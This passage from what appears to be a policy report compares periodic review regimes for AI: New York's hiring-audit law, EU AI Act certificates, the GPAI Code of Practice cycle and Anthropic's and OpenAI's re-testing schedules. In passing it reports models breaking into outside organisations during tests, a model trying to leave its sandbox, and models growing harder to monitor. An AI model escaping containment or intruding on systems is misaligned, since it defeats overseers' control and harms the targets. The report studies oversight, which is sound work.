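Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. This is the most direct evidence on the one-year limit, but it is hard to interpret because employers that stopped using their tools did not need a new audit, and reports from the last weeks of 2023 were not yet due for renewal when the search ended. These two explanations probably do not account for all 12 missing reports.

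Some renewals added little. A few 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports they replaced. The law allows this because the year runs from the date of the audit and employers may choose which period the data covers, so an auditor can produce a "new" audit by repeating an old calculation. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and an audit based on such scores meets the deadline without measuring anything about the tool.

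Comparing one year's audit with the next was difficult even when the data was new. Employers or auditors often overwrote the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address. Many reports also gave no version number for the tool, so a reader could not tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or a different group of applicants. A reassessment of Larch would be similarly hard to use if the developer overwrote the previous report.

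### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints from job applicants, who may not know they have anything to complain about if an employer breaks the law by not telling them about its tool. The city received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, which draws on a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog. The Comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to see whether the city would direct complaints correctly, and it did so for three of them.

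State auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's department had found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city has agreed to follow most of the recommendations. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

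### Whether the one-year limit is to blame

Most of the failures would have occurred without an expiry date. The students found few audits in the first four months of enforcement, when employers needed only a first audit and hardly any audits could have expired. If the law had required a single audit that never expired, employers would still have been able to decide whether the law covered them, and they would have had the same reasons to hide a bad result.

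An expiry date works only if somebody can see that it has passed. A hospital can ask a manufacturer for its device certificate and refuse to buy without one. New York has no register of hiring tools or their audits, so outsiders cannot tell an employer whose audit lapsed last month from one that has stopped using its tool. The employer must stop using the tool when the year is up, but it can carry on because nobody else knows there was a deadline.

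Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Both changes would make the one-year limit easier to enforce, but they would leave two gaps in it. The law should also restrict the age of the data, and it should require a new audit after a major change to the tool. At present, an employer whose vendor retrains a tool in February can arguably rely on January's audit for another 11 months.

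A law on released models would avoid part of New York's problem, because anyone can see whether Larch is on sale. But the problem would return if the law applied only to models that their developers judged dangerous, or only to uses inside a company. A regulator would then need a public list of the models covered and the date each approval ends, and the power to inspect records.

### EU certificates for high-risk AI systems

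The certificates in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems, not general-purpose models. A program for marking exams could count as a high-risk AI system, but Larch, the model inside it, would not need a certificate. The Act has separate duties for the most capable models.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, if the AI has a safety function and the product law requires an outside assessment. The second covers eight listed areas of use, including biometrics (for example, recognising faces), education, hiring and law enforcement. The provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. In some cases a notified body must check this and issue a certificate.

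Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The provider can apply to extend a certificate by up to the same period each time, but every extension requires a reassessment. If the notified body finds before the certificate expires that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline.

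Four years is a long time for software built on fast-changing technology. If a notified body had issued a four-year certificate in March 2023 for a system built on the first GPT-4, the certificate would still be valid in December 2026.

But few providers will need a certificate. The table is based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

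| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies official standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | None if the provider does it; otherwise at most four years |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body, or a public authority for police and immigration systems | At most four years |
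| The seven other listed areas, including hiring | The provider | None |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | At most five years for a certificate |

A manufacturer in the last row may also be able to assess its own product if the product law allows this and official standards cover all the AI requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body. It also moves machinery out of this part of the Act and into the machinery sector's own rules.

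A hiring tool therefore faces almost opposite rules in the two places. New York requires an independent audit every year but accepts any result. The EU will require the tool to meet quality standards, but the vendor will do the assessment, which will have no expiry date. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the seven other areas, but must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

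### Changes to a system after its assessment

Article 43(4) of the Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even for systems that providers assess themselves. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. American change control plans for medical devices follow the same idea.

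If the vendor of the exam-marking program replaced Larch with a newer model, the program would probably need a new assessment, unless the vendor had planned for the replacement or could show that it didn't affect compliance. But this requirement applies only when the system changes, so it would not apply if teachers discovered after two years that the unchanged program gave lower marks to pupils who write in a regional dialect.

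Article 72 is meant to deal with such discoveries by requiring providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to set a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Most of the listed uses have no certificate that will expire, so whether anyone looks at an unchanged system again will depend largely on the quality of this monitoring.

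### The postponed start

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The July amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU said it moved them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The late standards also affect how many certificates will be issued, since the provider of a biometric system can avoid a notified body only if suitable standards exist.

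A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties start can keep selling the same type without a certificate, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption avoids a rush of applications like the one that overwhelmed Europe's medical device assessors. It also rewards a vendor for releasing a system in November 2027 and then leaving the design alone. If its customers are private companies, the vendor could sell that system for many years without an outside assessment, even if a safer design became available.

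For 18 months, the amendment also lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products check the AI in those products. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin.

Evidence on how the EU's expiry dates work is therefore years away. A four-year certificate issued on the first day the new duties apply would expire in December 2031, and a five-year certificate for AI in a product would expire in August 2033.

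## The EU's continuing duties for the most capable AI models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are already in force, and they set no expiry dates for models. The developer of a highly capable model must keep assessing its risks for as long as it offers the model in the EU. Under a voluntary code that sets a timetable for this duty, the developer must revisit its safety justification when events undermine it and, for its most capable models, every six months. The six-month duty has exceptions, including one for models that have not changed.

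### Which models, and which duties

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can enter the class. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the developer can argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, and the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops.

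The threshold is a fixed number, so a model that exceeded it in 2023 still does, even if newer models have far surpassed that model. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and suggested raising it as one remedy. A higher threshold would keep the number of covered models small, but it could end the duties for older models that people still use.

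Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release and use. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The text, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires tests that reflect "the state of the art" but does not specify how often a developer must repeat them.

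### The assessment cycle

The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills that gap. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter requires two main documents, a framework and a Model Report. The framework contains the developer's general rules for judging and controlling risk across its models. In the Model Report, the developer must justify to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its claim that a particular model's risks are acceptable.

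| Duty | When it falls due | What the developer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter evaluations (Measure 1.2) | At trigger points the developer chooses | The model, often with automated tests |
| Full assessment (Measure 1.2) | Before release and for each required update of the Model Report | The model's systemic risks and safeguards |
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | The developer's general rules and whether it follows them |
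| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Continuously while the model is on offer | Use, misuse and outside findings |
| Incident report (Measure 9.3) | Within 2 to 15 days | The incident and the model's part in it |
| Model Report update after an event (Measure 7.6) | Within a reasonable time, or in advance if the developer is changing the model | Whether the justification still holds |
| Scheduled Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | Every six months, with exceptions | The same, for the developer's most capable models |

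In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Testers need tools and computing budgets that match those of a likely attacker. Under the Code, at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most risks. Outside evaluators normally have to run tests too.

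The developer must also allow a safety margin for later improvements in the model and for tests that understated its abilities. A developer that relied on METR's first time horizon for GPT-5 would have needed a margin of at least 55 per cent. In later assessments, the developer can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Nuclear operators do much the same in second reviews, but the EU rule lets the developer decide which results are still appropriate.

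Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter evaluations at trigger points that it has to justify in its framework. It could promise a test every three months, or choose only triggers unrelated to the calendar, such as an amount of training or a new group of users. These tests do not have to meet the quality standards of a full assessment, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper evaluation.

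The framework assessment is the only scheduled duty without exceptions. The developer checks whether the rules in its framework suit how it builds and sells models now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months, and whether it has broken any of those rules. It could meet this duty without retesting any models.

Monitoring after release is more likely to expose an outdated finding. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, paying people to report flaws, analysing usage records while protecting privacy, and searching forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning if available. The developer normally cannot block or delay publication of their findings for more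 than 30 working days. These evaluators may use methods the developer never considered, but the Code does not entitle them to records of how customers use the model, which is the kind of evidence that exposed the sepsis program.

The monitoring duty ends when the developer stops offering the model. People can keep using copies of an open-weight model after that date, and the Code does not oblige anyone to monitor those copies.

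Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. The developer has 2 days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

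Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. If the Code's five-day limit applies to the break-ins that Anthropic found in its records in July 2026, the five days began only then, although the earliest break-in had happened months before. The incident rule therefore depends on the developer's monitoring, because no deadline begins if the developer never searches its records and so never learns of an incident.

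### Events that reopen the justification

Under Measure 7.2, a Model Report must include the foreseeable conditions in which its own justification would no longer hold. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case wanted a similar statement from Google DeepMind. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

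- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its setting lets it do, such as use tools) have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per task.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
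- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier tests, materially improve test methods or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Almost everything that happened to Larch between January and December would qualify. The list even covers criminals' growing interest in the model, because the Code counts use by anyone.

Under the fourth ground, one developer's incident is a reason for others to act. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, every signatory with a similar model had reason to ask whether its own justification still held. Anthropic responded in this way by searching its test records. Under the fifth ground, a developer may have to reopen the report because someone has invented a better test, even if the developer has not changed its model or heard of any incident.

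The deadline for an update depends on what triggers it. If a developer plans a change to its model that requires an update, it must finish the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change. If dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, materially changed GPT-6 Astra's affordances or how people use it, the Code required OpenAI to complete an update before offering them in the EU.

When an outside event is grounds for updating the report, the developer should do so "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The Code sets no fixed deadline, so a reassessment could drag on, as the one at Fukushima Daiichi did. A maximum period, even a generous one, would make it easier to tell a careful reassessment from a neglected one.

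Outsiders may not learn that an update was due or that it took place. The AI Office gets access to the update within five working days of the developer's final approval, but the developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The six-month update and its exceptions

Measure 7.6 also requires developers to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months on each model that is among their most capable on the market. Each update must follow a full assessment. By comparison, nuclear reactors are usually reviewed every ten years, and a European device certificate lasts at most five years.

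The developer can skip the update in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

A model can also leave the scheduled cycle because its developer releases better ones. If a company releases a much stronger model every five months, each model may no longer be among the company's most capable by the time its first update is due. It could then stay on sale for years with only its original report, though the Code's event trigger would still apply.

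Focusing on the newest models makes some sense for misuse, but less for a model's own behavior, as Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to leave its sandbox showed. If reviews are scheduled based on capability, they will go to the stronger model even when the older one behaves worse.

The exception for similarly safe models is meant to spare developers from repeating the whole process for, say, a smaller and cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. To use it, the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

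A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the Code's full assessment. The weakness is that a model also qualifies if the developer released it before the Code was published, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The people who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as examples of models in the systemic-risk class. Both came out in spring 2025, so either could become a reference without a full assessment under the Code. A later model that scores no higher could then avoid outside evaluations and six-month updates because of that comparison. If better tests revealed a problem shared by the later model and its reference, the comparison between them would not change.

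If a reference model loses its status, a developer relying on it has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the full assessment it had skipped. The developer's own model can stay on sale in the meantime.

### An unchanged model with outdated tests

Suppose that Larch is in the systemic-risk class and is its developer's best model, and that the developer has signed the Code. In this version of the example, the company adds no browser or other tools. It releases Larch on 15 January and states in its Model Report that Larch solves 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens. The company considers the risk acceptable if the score is below 20 per cent, and its safety margin allows for the score to double.

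The six-month update would be due on 15 July, but the company can skip it because Larch's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since January.

In August, outside testers publish results for several models comparable to Larch. With 50 million tokens and a better way of organising long tasks, these models rise from 5 per cent to 30, the same jump AISI used as an illustration. Nobody has tried the method on Larch. The company does not add tools or retrain Larch, and on 15 January the next year it skips the second update for the same reason as the first.

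Two scheduled review dates have now passed without anyone being required to look at Larch, so a review depends on the event trigger. The August results seem to be a clear case of the fifth ground, since they improve test methods and suggest that the January score was too low. But the company could reply that results for other models do not materially undermine a report on Larch, and that it would need to test Larch to find out. The test might be cheap, as AISI's long runs were, but a bad result could be expensive, because under Measure 4.2 the company would have to add safeguards, restrict Larch or withdraw it until the risk was acceptable again. The company therefore has a reason to delay the test it needs to find out whether an update is due.

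Other parts of the cycle might catch the problem. The company's monitoring should pick up the August paper, and outside evaluators with access to Larch could run the new method. The framework assessment is also due in January, and a careful reviewer would ask whether the company's testing rules were still good enough. But this review could end with a promise to use larger budgets for the next model. A lighter evaluation would not help if the company only reran the previous January's automated tests.

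A stricter reading of the first exception would close part of the gap. The Code lists an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer as an example of a change in capabilities. If customers began to run Larch with 50 million tokens, the AI Office could argue that Larch's capabilities had changed, although its weights had not, and that the January update was due after all. The AI Office could settle this point through guidance, without a new law.

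That reading would not help with every kind of outdated test. Anthropic's new hacking exercise exposed behaviour that its earlier audits had missed because the testers' knowledge had improved, while the models' abilities and tools had not changed. A developer that learned of such an exercise could still rely on the exception until it had grounds to think its own report was wrong.

If no report arrives in July, the AI Office would find it hard to tell from outside whether the developer is correctly relying on an exception or has forgotten the deadline, and the Code does not require the developer to say which. New York's hiring law has the same defect. The AI Office can ask for the developer's records of its key decisions, but somebody there must first suspect that Larch's tests are out of date. In July 2025 the people who led the Code's drafting worried that nobody at the office had the job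 of following developments at the frontier, and asked for a team to do it.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, bring in independent experts to do so. The maximum fine is generally 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

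The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest measures. It lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The Commission can request mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, and every request must be necessary and appropriate.

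If Larch's developer ignored the August results, the Commission would therefore have to notice the problem, ask for documents, probably test Larch, and justify any restriction. Larch could remain on sale while it did so. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model.

These steps need staff with scarce skills. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The people who led the drafting had recommended a safety unit of 100. At the pace of the Gemini review, 40 people could examine about 27 models a year for one kind of risk if they did nothing else. In July, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the Commission also planned to expand its capacity to evaluate models, aiming to have this ready by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President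 Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

### Models and developers outside the cycle

Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111(3) of the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). By then, o3 and Claude Opus 4 will be more than two years old. The delay gives developers more time to reconstruct evidence about old models, though they could also avoid that work by withdrawing a model before the deadline. A backlog like the one in European device certification is unlikely, because there are far fewer models than devices and none has to wait for a certificate.

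The Code's intervals bind only companies that have signed it. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

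A developer that has not signed the Code still has the duties in Article 55. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*), which the Commission then assesses. The developer could propose a yearly review or rely on event triggers alone. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This gives companies some reason to accept the six-month rule. But the Code's timetable does not bind Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which have all published open-weight models, the hardest kind to withdraw.

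### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before August, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation. The Next Web reported that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

In August, the Commission took its first formal step under the new powers by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the questions concerned safety, security and training methods. The Commission left out some developers with which it was already in close contact, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said in an October speech that the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their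 models after release.

The most serious inquiries concern incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

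Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a legal defence. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The incidents happened in tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

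Measure 7.6 may offer another route for models that were already on sale or went on sale later. Even if the exclusion covers the test itself, the test produced evidence about a model that customers can use. A serious incident or near miss with that model or a similar one is a ground for updating the Model Report. The Commission could ask each company when it reopened its reports after July and what it changed. The published accounts of the inquiries do not mention a late or missing Model Report, so it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce the updates.

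Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for stronger enforcement. They object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. They also want the Commission to be ready to do more than request information, including evaluating models, issuing fines and removing models from the market. The objection applies especially to the exceptions in Measure 7.6, because the developer decides whether a model has changed.

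### Whether this is periodic review

The Code can reasonably be called a system of periodic review. A signatory must assess its framework every year and its most capable models every six months. It must compare them with current methods, much as a nuclear operator compares its plant with current standards, and consider new tools, new uses and incidents elsewhere. The draft nuclear guide accepts continuous programmes in place of a ten-yearly review if they achieve the same results, and the Code's monitoring and event triggers could form such a programme.

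The main objection is that no approval lapses, because the AI Office never approves a model. It receives the Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. A developer that misses an update may be fined, but it can still sell the model until the Commission intervenes.

This objection shows that the Code lacks the pressure of an expiry date, but it does not rule out periodic review. French reactors have no fixed end date either and still undergo full reviews. The exception for unchanged models is a bigger problem. EDF had to review even reactors it had not altered, because standards and knowledge had changed, but a signatory can skip the review in the same situation. The French regulator also ends each review with a decision on the reactor's future, whereas the AI Office can file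 a Model Report without deciding anything.

The Code therefore provides periodic review for a developer's leading models while they keep changing, but relies on monitoring and reviews triggered by specific events for older or unchanged ones. Those who led the drafting wanted the Commission to review the Code about every two years, starting in mid-2027. An amendment could then require any developer that relies on an exception to send the AI Office a short statement every six months, naming the exception and the new test methods it has considered. Under that rule, Larch's developer would have had to explain in January why it thought the August results did not matter.

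## How often developers re-test their models, and what US states require

The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer choose its own trigger points and judge whether its models have changed, so how often models are re-tested depends largely on the developer's own safety framework. Anthropic has come closest to a fixed schedule, promising since February 2026 to report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and the other large developers mostly test when they build something new. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to review their frameworks every year, but they can do this without re-testing any released model.

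### Intervals in months and in computing power

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both increases it fourfold.

A model in training keeps improving between tests, so the tests need a safety margin. Anthropic's was sixfold. A test at 1 unit of effective compute was supposed to show that the model would stay below the danger threshold up to 6 units. The next test was due at 4 units, which left a factor of 1.5 for error. Anthropic (2026) reviews the first year on its policy page and reports that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this margin. The company removed the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it could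 not predict the margin with confidence.

A rule that requires re-testing only when effective compute grows would never require another test of a released model that nobody is training any more. Larch, for example, has the same effective compute in December as in January. Re-testing after a set number of months can at least catch improvements in prompts, tools and testing methods, which affect old models as well as new ones.

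OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with similar numerical thresholds, but replaced them with more general wording in 2025. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

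### How Anthropic's interval changed

The table follows the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's announcements.

| Version | Interval | What it applies to | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Three months, or fourfold growth | Tests of dangerous capabilities | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months of accumulated improvements, or fourfold growth | The same | Three months had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
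| 3.0, February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | All released models and some internal ones | More transparency and accountability |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged, but a report may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | The same | Very recent changes were hard to include at short notice |

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six after finishing its latest tests three days late. It disclosed the delay and argued that the extra days had produced better results. The longer interval was meant to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability).

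The three-day delay did no harm. The argument that a longer interval improves test quality is plausible, since a larger testing budget alone can change a hacking score severalfold. But Anthropic could have kept a lighter test every three months and added a thorough one every six. The company also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A longer interval gives testers time to fix such gaps but does not ensure that they will.

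Since the February 2026 rewrite, the interval has applied to Risk Reports instead of capability tests. Each report must describe every covered model's capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and remaining risk, as well as any departures in the company's practices from the previous report. Anthropic must therefore reassess older released models even if it has not changed them, which the EU's six-month rule does not ensure.

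The policy gives less assurance about how closely anyone will examine the models. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group and to justify the grouping. This saves work, but models that seem similar may behave differently, as Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors did when researchers tested whether they would leave a sandbox.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of discovering that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models. Neither rule covers new problems found in a model already on sale. If someone found a serious flaw in an old Claude model a week after a Risk Report, the policy would let Anthropic wait up to six months to reassess the risk in public. Anthropic did publish its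 findings about the July 2026 break-ins within weeks, though neither rule required it to.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic published a pilot report before making the promise. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. It concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The report came out on 28 October, when its evidence was some months old.

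Anthropic published its first report under the new policy in February 2026 and the next on 14 August, a little under six months later. The second report was on schedule, near the end of the permitted range. In April, Anthropic also published a separate risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, assessing the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's main argument still led to "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The rating also covers a stronger internal model, known as Model 2, so it does not show how much the evidence about any one released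 model had worsened.

Under the policy, a higher rating does not automatically restrict a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If the company relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. After the August report, Axios found that Anthropic was not broadly slowing development.

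The report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The danger is limited because the conversations were with contractors rather than the public, but the lapse lasted almost twice as long as the longest interval between two reports. Reporting on a schedule does not guarantee that anyone will notice a missing safeguard between reports.

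thezvi makes a related objection. Part of Anthropic's case is that its monitoring would reveal seriously misaligned behaviour, yet the company found the first three break-ins in its own test records only when events at OpenAI led it to search them. The commentary is nonetheless fairly positive about the reports. Its author had expected little from them and changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it could have kept to itself.

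The August report describes the situation as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which was the earliest date the new rule allowed. If the next report appears at the six-month limit, in February 2027, the public's most recent systematic account will by then be seven months old. Anthropic may include later information, as it did with the cybersecurity incidents, but it does not promise that this information will be complete.

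Outside review has a similar timing problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. But the February report and METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Mythos Preview. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to thezvi, did not. The policy requires an outside review only if both a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

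### Checks that became cheaper, and one that stopped

Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals with target dates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments. Anthropic's log (2026) shows that it moved one security deadline from May to September to prioritize other security work. It also finished one goal early, and that result is relevant to how often a developer can realistically test its models.

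Anthropic built an automated system to attack its filters against biological weapons and compared it with human competitors in its bug bounties, which pay people to find flaws. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. For these filters, which are only one kind of safeguard, this greatly weakens the objection that short intervals between reviews lead to rushed tests.

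In October Anthropic also reported that it had stopped a routine check of whether samples of its training data matched the principles it sets for Claude. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a later rerun found nothing either. Dropping it was a reasonable use of staff, but it shows why any voluntary schedule is hard to maintain. A check for a rare failure will usually find nothing, and after a few clean results it looks like a waste of time.

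### OpenAI and the other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links testing to deployment. It applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to any significant change in how an existing model is deployed that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Examples include publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant features. The framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI promises to watch for better methods and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but the framework sets no deadline for reviewing an unchanged model.

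OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, adds the EU Code's six-month review schedule for models covered by the AI Act. The wording is slightly looser than the Code's. OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report on its most capable models every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code lets a developer skip an update only if the model's tendencies, and what its setting allows it to do, have also stayed the same.

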